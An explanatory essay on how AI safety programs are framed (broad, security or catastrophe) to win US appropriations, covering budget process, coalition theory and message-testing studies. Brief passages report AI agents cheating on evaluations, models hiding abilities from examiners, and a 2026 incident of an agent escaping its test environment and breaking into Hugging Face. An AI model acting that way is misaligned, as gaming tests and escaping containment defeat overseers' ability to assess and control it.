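# Broad or Catastrophe-Focused: How AI Safety Programs Are Framed to Win Public Money

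## What is big-tent framing, and how does Congress fund a program?

AI safety is research and testing meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of the field's worry is about worst cases, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its operators can no longer control. Governments fund some of this work, and anyone who asks them for more money has to say what it is for.

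An advocate seeking money for AI safety in Washington has roughly two options. She can explicitly ask for money to prevent an AI catastrophe, but she may get nothing if legislators find the idea far-fetched or don't want a vote for it on their record. Or she can ask for money for "trustworthy AI", which hardly anyone opposes. This may bring in a good deal of money, but the agency that receives it may not spend it on the work she cares about.

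Big-tent framing presents a program under a label broad enough for supporters with different aims to back, such as "trustworthy AI", "standards" or "innovation". Catastrophe framing openly justifies a program as a way to prevent mass-casualty or civilization-scale harm, including loss of control over AI. Security framing justifies a program by national security threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. It is narrower than big-tent framing and doesn't always involve catastrophe. A deliberately engineered pandemic would fit both security and catastrophe framing, but a chemical attack that kills forty people would fit only security framing.

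Suppose a government laboratory wants to put a new AI model in front of a simulated company network and measure how far the model can break in without human help. The staff, the computers and the cost are the same whatever the laboratory writes in its budget request. It could write any of these (all invented):

- Big tent: "American businesses will adopt AI faster if they have reliable measurements of what it can do."
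- Security: "Hostile states could use this model to attack hospitals and power grids, and we need to know before they try."
- Catastrophe: "An AI system that can break into computers on its own could escape human control, and very large numbers of people could die."

Each is a fair reason to run the test, but they differ in what else they would justify. The big-tent sentence would justify checking whether a model reads invoices correctly equally well, so a manager short of money could run that test instead without breaking a promise. The catastrophe sentence wouldn't justify the invoice test, but it would cover an experiment on whether a model hides its abilities from its examiners. The security sentence fits that experiment badly because the experiment involves no enemy.

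Much of the argument over framing concerns two government bodies. The US center is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The center began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and took a name containing "Super Intelligence" (CAISSI) in 2026. The UK institute, its British counterpart, opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

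Official American wording at the end of 2026 relies on big-tent and security framing. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* groups AI research at NIST with quantum and weather research, as work "to enhance American competitiveness". The US center's duties, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, focus mainly on security, and its evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list also includes resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, but it does not include loss of control.

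### From a request to a budget

A program at NIST gets its money through an appropriation, a law that provides money an agency may spend, normally for a single fiscal year beginning on 1 October. According to Saturno and Lynch's *The Appropriations Process* (2023), a Congressional Research Service report, the process starts with the president's budget request, which is due in early February and sometimes late. Congress can depart from the request and fund a program that the White House leaves out. For fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration requested $67.4 billion for the bill that covers NIST, and the final law provided $82.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

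The House and the Senate each have an appropriations committee with 12 subcommittees, each of which writes one spending bill. The Commerce, Justice, Science bill funds NIST, along with the FBI, federal prisons, the census and NASA. The subcommittee usually works under a ceiling on its total, so more money for AI testing leaves less for prisons or telescopes. Its members question agency officials at hearings and take requests from colleagues for sums of money or particular wording. Advocacy groups also send letters. The chair then presents a draft, the subcommittee and the full committee amend it, and the full committee votes. An advocate's choice of words probably matters most at this stage, because a few dozen legislators and their staff settle items that few other members will look at.

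The committee normally publishes a written report with its bill. The text that tells agencies how to divide the money is called report language, and small programs can depend on it entirely. The 2026 law provides about $1.25 billion for NIST's main research account. The US center's share appears in the explanatory statement that House and Senate negotiators wrote to go with the law. The negotiators set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of this for the center, as quoted by the budget-tracking service Federal Budget IQ. Read literally, "up to" sets only a ceiling, so NIST could spend nothing on the center and still comply. Even the full $10 million would be about half of one percent of NIST's $1.85 billion.

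Report language does not bind an agency the way a statute does, but agencies mostly follow it, presumably in part because the same committees will decide their funding the next year. Congress can also give report language more weight by citing it in the law. The 2026 act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), has a clause that gives the negotiators' statement the same standing as one from a formal conference committee. Agencies treat conference statements as the most authoritative guide to what Congress meant, though such statements are still not law. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Report Language* (2023) explains that when a member asks for wording in the bill itself, the subcommittee may put a version of it in the report instead. This gives the member something to show supporters while leaving the agency more freedom.

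After committee, the bill goes to the floor of each chamber. In the House, members can usually offer only the amendments that the Rules Committee has cleared. In the Senate, ending debate takes 60 votes, so a majority party with fewer seats than that needs votes from the other party to pass the bill. Both chambers must then pass identical text, which they may negotiate in a conference committee or by sending amendments back and forth. Funding amounts can change a lot at this stage. *House appropriators advance fiscal 2026 Commerce Dept. budget bill* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the House committee's bill for 2026 had $1.28 billion for NIST. The final law had over half a billion dollars more. For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) has again proposed a low amount, $1.30 billion, so that figure is weak evidence of what NIST will receive.

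Between fiscal years 1977 and 2023, Congress enacted all its regular spending bills before the year began only four times, most recently for 1997. When it is late, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that typically funds agencies at the previous year's rate and bars them from starting new programs. Some stopgaps last the whole year, as the one for 2025 did. The 2027 budget is at this stage now. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reported a stopgap that runs to 11 December. The Senate committee released its bill for NIST only in mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year. By the end of November, another stopgap was the most likely outcome, according to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, and one senator on the committee expected it to last into February or March. These delays favor advocates whose programs already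 have money, since those programs tend to keep it while Congress can't agree and new proposals have to wait.

Congress can also provide money outside this calendar, through supplemental appropriations for urgent and unforeseen needs. Saturno and Lynch describe these as usually skipping the committee drafting stage and giving agencies money they can commit at once. Catastrophe framing that would fail in an ordinary year might succeed after a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible incident that moves a risk up the political agenda, such as an AI-run cyberattack that closed a region's hospitals for a week. But advocates can't plan on such an event, and the money may go toward the specific problem it exposed.

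### Authorization and appropriation

An authorization is a law that creates a program or sets a spending level for it, but usually provides no money. Newspaper readers and some advocates mistake it for funding.

Suppose Congress passes an AI Hazards Act, which creates an Office of AI Hazards and authorizes $50 million a year for it. The authorization itself provides no money. The next spring, the appropriators, who sit on a different committee from the one that wrote the act, can give the office $50 million, $8 million, or nothing. Under the rules of both chambers, the authorized $50 million works as a cap.

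Suppose no such act passes, but appropriators set aside $8 million for NIST to test AI hazards. Under House and Senate rules, money is supposed to go only to programs that an earlier law has authorized. Congress can fund the work anyway, and the appropriation then in effect serves as the authorization, so NIST can hire people and start testing. But unless Congress says otherwise, the money is available for only one year, and the next year's appropriators can end the program by leaving out the sentence that funds it.

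The US center has received money without a founding law of its own. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law and authorize funding for it. If the bill passed, the center's purpose would be written in statute, which is harder to remove than a line in a committee report. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

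### Four things that can survive

An AI safety program's name, budget line, staff and original aim can each survive a change of administration without the others, so saying only that the program survived or died is too coarse.

The name is the easiest to observe and often the least informative. In September 2026 President Trump ordered all executive departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The center's current name fits that order, which did not require any judgment about the center's work. Other renamings do reflect a change of purpose, so a new name is a reason to check the other three.

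A budget line shows how much money Congress provided for a program, but not how much the agency spent. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an advocacy group's analysis from November 2026, describes growing concern in Congress that science agencies delay money, redirect it or fail to spend it. If a program's line begins with "up to", it sets only a maximum, so the figure to look for is the amount spent.

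A program can lose staff while keeping its name and funding, and budget tables won't show the loss. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the US center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which is based on a report by the news site The Information. Whether the move weakens the center's work depends on what the three do in their new posts and who replaces them. A small technical unit can lose much of its ability to run difficult tests when a few people leave.

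The original aim is the hardest to check. It is hard even to define under a big tent, because supporters had several aims from the start. AI safety advocates want to prevent catastrophic harm, and for them, dilution occurs when money won under a broad label goes to other aims. Statements of purpose are poor evidence of whether this has happened. When the Commerce Department first renamed the center, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's statement for an advocacy group, referred to "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". A group that wants the center to keep its support has good reason to describe the change that way. What the staff choose to test is better evidence, though it seldom points to a single aim. The center's recent output includes an assessment of a Chinese company's open-weight model and a post about AI agents that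 cheat on evaluations. The assessment could serve trade rivalry or the search for dangerous capabilities, depending on what the staff measured. The work on cheating bears more directly on catastrophe, since a test that a model can game can't show whether the model is dangerous, but a company buying accounting software would also want that work done.

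## Why might AI safety need a broad label to win public money?

Where people who fear a catastrophe and companies that buy software want the same tests, some advocates of AI safety spending would ask for money under a label that suits both groups. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI safety program needs money every year, so it needs a majority in each chamber again and again, usually with votes from both parties.
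2. Few legislators rank AI catastrophe high among their concerns.
3. A vague label lets each supporter read in her own reason for backing the program.
4. So a broad label wins money that a label naming catastrophe would not.

The conclusion follows only if the people who decide on the money respond to the label. It is far from obvious that they do when the program is a small item in a very large spending bill. If most legislators never vote on the program separately, it could name AI catastrophe and get funded even though hardly any of them care about that risk.

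### How a vague label gathers support

Politics depends on ambiguity, according to *Policy Paradox*, a textbook on political reasoning (Stone, 2012). People who want the same policy for different reasons can support it together, and opponents can each claim victory from one compromise. A senator worried about Chinese competition, one worried about biased hiring software and one worried about engineered viruses could all vote for "trustworthy AI" without persuading each other. Ambiguity also lets a legislature pass a loosely worded law and leave disputes over the details to an agency. For AI testing, this leaves NIST's managers to decide what "trustworthy" covers.

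The supporters Stone describes can know that they disagree, but Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, is interested in cases where supporters don't realize it. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, Critch (2023) coined "conflationary alliance" for an alliance that forms because its members use one word for different things. Over about ten years, he asked people what they meant by "consciousness". From roughly thirty conversations, he recalls 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake, and a sense of balance. Almost everyone thought consciousness was valuable, and more than 80% of those he told about the other answers seemed surprised by them. This is weak evidence about consciousness, since Critch took few notes and was reporting from memory, but the mechanism he proposes doesn't depend much on the interviews. He argues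 that more people can support a word when it covers more meanings, and that its supporters then have a reason not to define it, because a definition would split them.

Critch lists "safety" and "alignment" as words that may also work this way, though he doesn't argue the point. In *Conflationary Alliances*, the introduction to a series of posts on the subject, he adds "interpretability" and says that big-tent politics tends to produce such alliances, though it doesn't have to. His policy is to build on a conflated word only where he is willing to acknowledge openly that people mean different things by it.

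Such an alliance can backfire on AI safety advocates. Suppose a House member supports money for "AI safety" because she thinks it means protecting children from chatbots, then learns at a hearing that the center spent the money testing whether models deceive their examiners. She may feel misled, and she could be harder to win over next year than if nobody had approached her. Opponents can also define the term themselves, and will naturally choose its least popular meaning. Finally, support based on a misunderstanding doesn't extend to stricter measures. Someone who voted for $10 million while picturing better chatbots has no particular reason to support limits on training very powerful systems. This last problem should worry advocates of an international pause in AI development much more than those who want a modest testing budget. What the House member had in mind may not matter for a testing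 budget, but legislators need to understand why anyone would want a pause, and a vague label delays that explanation.

There is a similar dispute over whether AI safety should become a mass movement. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will act on AI regardless and that the organized groups that take part will shape the result, so AI safety advocates should ally with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance and data centers. Anton Leicht, a policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, worries that a movement trying to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping existential risk. The article replies that existential risk already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so it may need a coalition to be considered at all. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks existential risk would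 do well by itself, but it doesn't answer Leicht's worry, because a coalition only helps if its eventual bill addresses existential risk, its weakest member's concern.

### The April 2026 letter

On 21 April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that advocates on AI policy, and 25 other organizations wrote to House appropriators asking them to fund NIST and its AI center. The letter is a good example of broad framing. The signers include FAR.AI, which does technical research on AI safety, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a group best known for a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They also include two trade associations, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Alliance for Digital Innovation; Workday, which sells software for managing employees; the think tank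 Third Way; and the consumer group Public Knowledge.

The signers' main reason is competition. They want NIST to help keep America's "edge in this fast-developing technology" and to support the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. They also say that measuring what AI systems can do and what risks they pose will build public trust and so encourage innovation "while safeguarding the public from harm". They want technical standards too, which they consider a prerequisite for federal AI governance. The letter has nothing about catastrophe, loss of control, weapons or national security. The last omission is the most surprising, because security is the main focus of the center's official duties. The word "security" appears only once, in a list of kinds of technical work.

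The Federation of American Scientists (2024) and Public Knowledge (2025) each published an earlier letter that shares several paragraphs with this one, so comparing the three shows what changed.

| | April 2024 | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Senate appropriators | House appropriators | House appropriators |
| Signers | 88 | 24 | 26 |
| Name used for the center | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
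| What NIST would do | "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI" | "safeguard and promote AI" | "support AI innovation, interpretability, testing, security, and evaluation" |
| Sum requested | $47.7 million extra | $47.7 million extra | an increase, with no figure |
| Misuse or national security as a reason | no | yes | no |

"Regulate" disappeared first, and "safety" followed after it was dropped from the center's name. But "interpretability", the study of what goes on inside an AI model, is new in 2026 and closer to safety researchers' interests than anything in the older lists. A legislator's aide could easily take it to mean that AI products should explain themselves to customers. The 2026 letter also leaves out the 2024 and 2025 signers' description of themselves as "organizations focused on a wide range of AI policy goals", which is roughly the kind of open acknowledgment that Critch recommends.

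Still, calling the signers a conflationary alliance would be a stretch. They are professional policy organizations, and the staff of FAR.AI and Workday presumably know, better than a reader would, that they want different things from NIST.

The letter with the most signers asked for money for an AI Safety Institute and used the word "regulate", which counts against the view that the word "safety" puts off supporters. Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Palantir all signed it, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of human extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone. None of them signed in 2026. SIIA also joined more than 60 organizations in 2024 in urging Congress to write the AI Safety Institute into law, for the sake of innovation, competitiveness and national security. Trade associations could therefore support a program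 with "safety" in its name for their own reasons. "Safety" was itself a broad label in 2024, and the later letters may have fewer signers for reasons unrelated to wording, such as companies' caution under a new administration or less effort spent collecting signatures.

The letters' breadth also had little visible effect on the center's budget. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024. The 88 signers then asked for $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work, but Congress passed a full-year stopgap that kept the arrangement as it was. The ceiling was again $10 million for fiscal 2026, even though the center had a new name, there was a different president, and advocates had changed their reasons. The simplest explanation is inertia. The center might have lost its money without the softer wording, but we can't tell from three years of the same figure.

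### Does the program need its own majority?

The argument for breadth starts from the need for majorities, and political scientists have disagreed about how large a coalition legislators should want. William Riker's "size principle" holds that people dividing a fixed prize will form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*). Each member beyond the number needed to win would take a share and contribute nothing. Three of five legislators can split $30 million into $10 million each, but if they let in the other two, everyone gets $6 million.

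Riker's reasoning suggests that AI safety advocates should stop recruiting once they have enough votes, because every extra supporter of "trustworthy AI" has a claim on the $10 million. But his principle applies strictly to zero-sum games in which the players know everything relevant and can pay each other for support. When leaders aren't sure how people will vote, they have a good reason to recruit more supporters than the minimum. The size principle also needs some account of how a coalition's total winnings translate into each member's share, because people join coalitions for their own share. Butterworth (1971) took up this problem in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*.

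Weingast (1979), in *A rational choice perspective on congressional norms*, began from the observation that when Congress hands out projects, nearly every district gets one, contrary to what Riker's principle predicts. To illustrate his explanation with invented numbers, suppose five legislators each have a project that would bring their own district $10 million in benefits and cost $6 million, with all five districts sharing the cost.

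- If one legislator proposes her project alone, the other four districts each pay $1.2 million for nothing, so it fails.
- If three legislators pass their three projects together, each district pays $3.6 million. The three winners gain $6.4 million each and the two losers are $3.6 million worse off. A legislator who has a 60% chance of being among the winners can expect to gain $2.4 million on average.
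- If all five projects pass, each district pays $6 million, receives $10 million, and gains $4 million for certain.

Before anyone knows who will be in the majority, all five legislators prefer a norm under which everyone gets something. With *N* legislators and projects worth *b* that cost *c*, each member expects to gain (*N* + 1)/2*N* times (*b* − *c*) from a bare majority and the full *b* − *c* if everyone is included. In a large legislature, inclusion is worth almost twice as much. This holds only if *b* is larger than *c*. If the projects are worth less than they cost, passing all of them wastes more money. Political scientists call this norm universalism, and they call the vote trading that produces such packages logrolling.

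The votes on fiscal 2026 funding fit Weingast's prediction much better than Riker's. On 8 January 2026, the House took up a package of three spending bills and voted separately to keep the part that funds NIST, by 375 to 47, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Thursday, January 8th, 2026* (2026). Republicans split 171 to 40 and Democrats 204 to 7, so neither party could have supplied the necessary 212 votes alone. The whole package then passed by 397 to 28. A week later, the Senate ended debate by 85 to 14 and passed the package by 82 to 15, according to the Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Thursday, January 15, 2026* (2026).

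So advocates are right that the money needs votes from both parties. But members were voting on a huge bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee put the part containing NIST at $78.0 billion in base discretionary spending, and the center's $10 million is about one dollar in every 7,800 of that. (The Congressional Research Service gives a broader total of $82.6 billion.) In its summary of the bill, the committee explained NIST's budget in half a sentence about leadership in quantum science and AI, and did not mention the center. A member who strongly disliked the center is unlikely to have voted against funding the FBI, NASA and the weather service to get rid of it.

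The reasons members gave for their votes fit this. IssueVoter's *Increasing national security funding and decreasing non-defense funding for FY2026?* quotes Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who supported the other two parts of the package, complaining about debt and fraud, and a supporter talking about clean water in Upstate New York. The House Appropriations Committee's *WTAS* (2026), a collection of endorsements, presents the package as funding "America First work". When the House passed it, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said both parties were "prioritizing American leadership on AI", according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. But there's no sign in the vote itself that many members were thinking about AI.

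NIST's budget also seems to be a product of universalism. MacKenzie's statement celebrates its growth from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. But *The Week of May 4, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports that the House's proposal for 2027 would give NIST about $1 billion excluding earmarks, which are sums that Congress directs to particular projects at individual members' request. That is $160 million less than in 2026, which implies that NIST had around $1.16 billion outside earmarks that year, the same as its whole budget the year before. If the figures are comparable, nearly all of the increase went to earmarks.

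Weingast's model supports bundling, but bundling doesn't require vagueness. When a legislator gets a bridge for her district, everyone voting knows it's a bridge. In principle, legislators could accept an item called "preventing AI catastrophe, $10 million" in the same way, as somebody else's project. It would need at least one well-placed member who wants it enough to use a favor on it and nobody who objects enough to block it, but not a majority that believes in AI catastrophe. The analogy is imperfect because AI testing doesn't benefit any one district, so it lacks the natural sponsor that a bridge has.

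Advocates can also trade openly outside the budget. Leicht's *A Coalition For The Future* describes a proposed "grand bargain" in which safety advocates would get federal safety rules for the most advanced models, and people who want faster AI development would get a federal law overriding most state AI laws. Few of the people he discussed it with at a conference would have turned the deal down, but he found deep distrust, with each camp suspecting the other of planning to cheat. A vague label may have an underrated advantage here, because it doesn't require either side to trust the other to keep a specific promise.

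### Who is the label for?

If most members never consider the center, the label has to persuade the few who do. Advocates evidently think the people to reach are the appropriations leaders. The April 2026 letter went to four people: the chair and the senior Democrat of the House Appropriations Committee, and their counterparts on its Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittee, Hal Rogers and Grace Meng. When Carson (2026) wrote the same month to support more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, he copied in Rogers, Meng and the two leaders of the Senate subcommittee, Jerry Moran and Chris Van Hollen.

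A new label probably doesn't hide much from this group. Moran received the 2024 letter about the AI Safety Institute, and Rogers and Meng received the 2025 one. They or their aides can work out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the same unit. They may also have reasons to fund NIST that don't involve AI. For example, NIST is headquartered in Maryland, which Van Hollen represents.

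A broad label can still be useful to people who aren't fooled by it. A subcommittee chair who already likes the program has to justify it to his party's leaders, the White House, and any reporter who asks. "Standards and innovation" gives him something uncontroversial to put in the report. On this view, the label wins few votes but helps avoid objections. Advocates could then explain their worries about catastrophe privately to a handful of staff while the public text stays bland, but a private explanation wouldn't bind NIST.

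Relying on so few people is also risky, because one retirement can remove a program's only sponsor. A broad public coalition reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it. About two weeks after the April letter, House appropriators considered their 2027 bill, which included a cut to NIST. Meng objected in much the same terms as the letter's signers, calling for more "investments in science that grow our economy". She was in the minority, and the cut stayed in the bill.

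The same bill funds NASA's planetary defense program, whose stated purpose is to find asteroids that could hit the Earth, so these few people don't always insist on a bland label. But AI safety may be harder to argue for, because its advocates are warning of something that hasn't happened yet, while astronomers can show a subcommittee chair the crater from the last large impact.

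## Will legislators and voters support a program that names catastrophe?

The case for a broad label assumes that an open request for money to prevent an AI catastrophe would fail. Most of the relevant experiments tested members of the public, who don't vote on budgets. The evidence on legislators is messier, but there is far more of it than a year ago, because a series of incidents in 2026 led members of both parties to talk openly about losing control of AI.

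### What the message experiments measured

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (here, the risk that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad). Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. The aim was to find out what might get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

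This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages against each other. Roughly, a message gains a point whenever someone picks it as the most compelling of the four and loses a point whenever someone picks it as the least. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so a hypothetical message picked as best 700 times and as worst 1,400 times would score −700 divided by 3,500, or −0.2. Every question adds one point and subtracts one, so the points sum to zero, and some theme must come last even if all 18 messages work well.

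If the best message led 30 readers in 100 to write to Congress, the ranking would be the same whether the worst led 25 or only 2. Telling these cases apart would take a comparison group that read no message, which this design doesn't have. The result can help someone choose a slogan, but it doesn't measure how much support an honest request would lose.

The survey is also stronger evidence against warning of extinction than against warning of catastrophe in general. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and an AI-assisted biological attack that killed millions would also be a catastrophe. The weapons messages appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which matters to advocates who need Republican votes.

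Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why existential risk did poorly: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They acknowledge that all three come from research on other subjects and that nobody has shown they apply to AI. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They reply that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities. If that is right, warnings about AI should become more persuasive once AI systems have done something frightening, but this test took place about nine months before the incidents of July 2026.

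In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest and social movements, ran a randomized trial in Britain in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. Human extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for job losses and 100 for environmental harms. Job losses did much worse than in the American test, so the order of the everyday harms seems to depend on the country or the method, but extinction's last place looks more robust. Still, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so many people will do something small about AI if asked.

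Some critics of catastrophe framing worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. An advocate in a broad coalition can therefore probably mention loss of control in a letter without making a consumer group's members less interested in hiring software. But a change in concern just after reading a headline may not last until the next budget.

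These studies measured worry or willingness to campaign. Passing a $10 million testing budget requires little of either, so a message that doesn't motivate people to protest might still be fine in a committee report.

### The dispute over plain speech

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Nate Soares argues that advocates who fear extinction should say so. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the essay accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He is replying to people who would rather talk about lost jobs, AI-assisted terrorism or the water that data centers use. Soares thinks listeners can tell when someone is arguing for a cause that isn't their real one, because the arguments sound slightly wrong. He thinks they then conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something.

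Soares also thinks the disguise is unnecessary. He recalls a dinner at which guests brought up AI-assisted terrorism, and a sitting elected official replied that his own fears were much worse. The official worried that someone could build self-improving AI within three years and that it could wipe out humanity. Soares adds that a good response to deepfakes or bioterrorism wouldn't stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also says there may be too little time to introduce the subject to legislators gradually.

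The dinner is weak evidence, since officials who go to dinners about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues. An official might also say something at dinner that he wouldn't want in a committee report under his name. Soares concedes that the sympathetic officials he has met can't solve the problem unless many more join them. His point about deepfakes and bioterrorism is strongest for people who want to stop superintelligence altogether. It is weaker for a testing budget, because a laboratory that can measure whether a model helps someone make a virus already has many of the people and computers it would need to measure whether the model evades its operators.

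His argument from honesty probably applies best to spending, because advocates return to the same few appropriations offices every year and need the staff to keep believing them.

The campaign group ControlAI has tried plain speech on a larger scale, briefing lawmakers directly about extinction and superintelligence. More than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties have publicly backed its campaign. Gabriel Alfour, who devised much of the group's strategy, defended it in "The Spectre haunting the 'AI Safety' Community" (February 2026). He argues that most politicians have never heard the argument about extinction because the people who believe it are too anxious about seeming respectable to make it.

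That is much better evidence than a dinner, because these politicians put their names to it. It refutes the strong claim that no serious politician will engage with the subject. It doesn't show how a typical legislator would react, since those who accept a briefing on extinction are likely to be more receptive. None of them had to give anything up to sign. In Britain, ministers and the Treasury largely decide what departments spend, so a backbencher's signature does not itself secure funding. AI systems also became far more capable while these conversations were going on, and politicians may have been responding to that more than to anyone's candor.

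Trippenbach and colleagues take the opposing view, accepting that the risk of extinction is real but wanting advocates to start with harms people already recognize. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could produce mandatory testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, and governments could then use the same measures against catastrophic risks. The group admits that this strategy could stall. Legislators might satisfy angry parents with an age limit on chatbots and do nothing more, which would not address a model that escapes from a laboratory.

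The two sides partly have different audiences in mind. ControlAI briefs lawmakers individually, often with time for questions, while message testers want a sentence that persuades a stranger in a few seconds. An advocate trying to pass a law that large companies oppose may need that kind of public support, but for a small line in a spending bill, the briefings are a closer comparison. One endorsement that Soares quotes suggests that a briefing could succeed without fully convincing the lawmaker. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, doubts that AI will cause human extinction but thinks that "prudent steps" against the worst cases are worth taking.

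### Approval, signatures and votes

American voters want the government to do something about AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of respondents wanted safety guardrails for AI systems. The number is so high partly because "guardrails" is a broad label that could cover anything from a ban on superintelligence to a warning message on a homework app.

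AI has also become a voting issue. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls from the November 2026 midterm elections in which more than half of American voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The survey and the exit polls used different questions, so the change is hard to measure. The exit polls also combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills, so the result would include voters who were angry only about infrastructure near their homes.

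A legislator risks nothing by agreeing with such a poll. Signing a bill that mentions loss of control is somewhat riskier, because an opponent can quote it. The appropriators who put money for the same purpose into a spending bill also have to defend their choice. But for everyone else, voting for the money may be easier than signing, since they never have to discuss one small line in a huge package. So the number of signatures would not prove whether legislators will provide the money.

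### What the 2026 incidents changed

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, put loss of control into a bill before any of the 2026 incidents, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a program that tests advanced AI systems and evaluates the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), these could include loss of control and a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon, as well as serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets. So even this bill, one of the plainest in Congress about catastrophe, covers broader harms, and a senator who finds loss of control far-fetched could support the program because of jobs.

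In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was trying to cheat on an evaluation, and no human had told it to. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to outside organizations during security tests. In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction.

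Hawley and Blumenthal cited the break-ins in a letter pressing congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do to "our cyber infrastructure" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A year after its introduction, the bill had better arguments behind it but still hadn't received a vote, and Blumenthal again urged colleagues to support it at a hearing on 30 September. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to start again. Even if it passes, the Energy Department will need an appropriation to run the program.

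The incidents qualify as focusing events, though it isn't obvious which of them mattered most. By 10 September, three senators were negotiating an AI safety bill: Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee; and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that sources close to the talks attributed them largely to Coxon's resignation. This is surprising if talk of extinction repels politicians, because Coxon explicitly warned of extinction. The break-ins had probably made the warning more believable, since a resigning employee who predicts disaster is easier to dismiss when no AI system has ever escaped.

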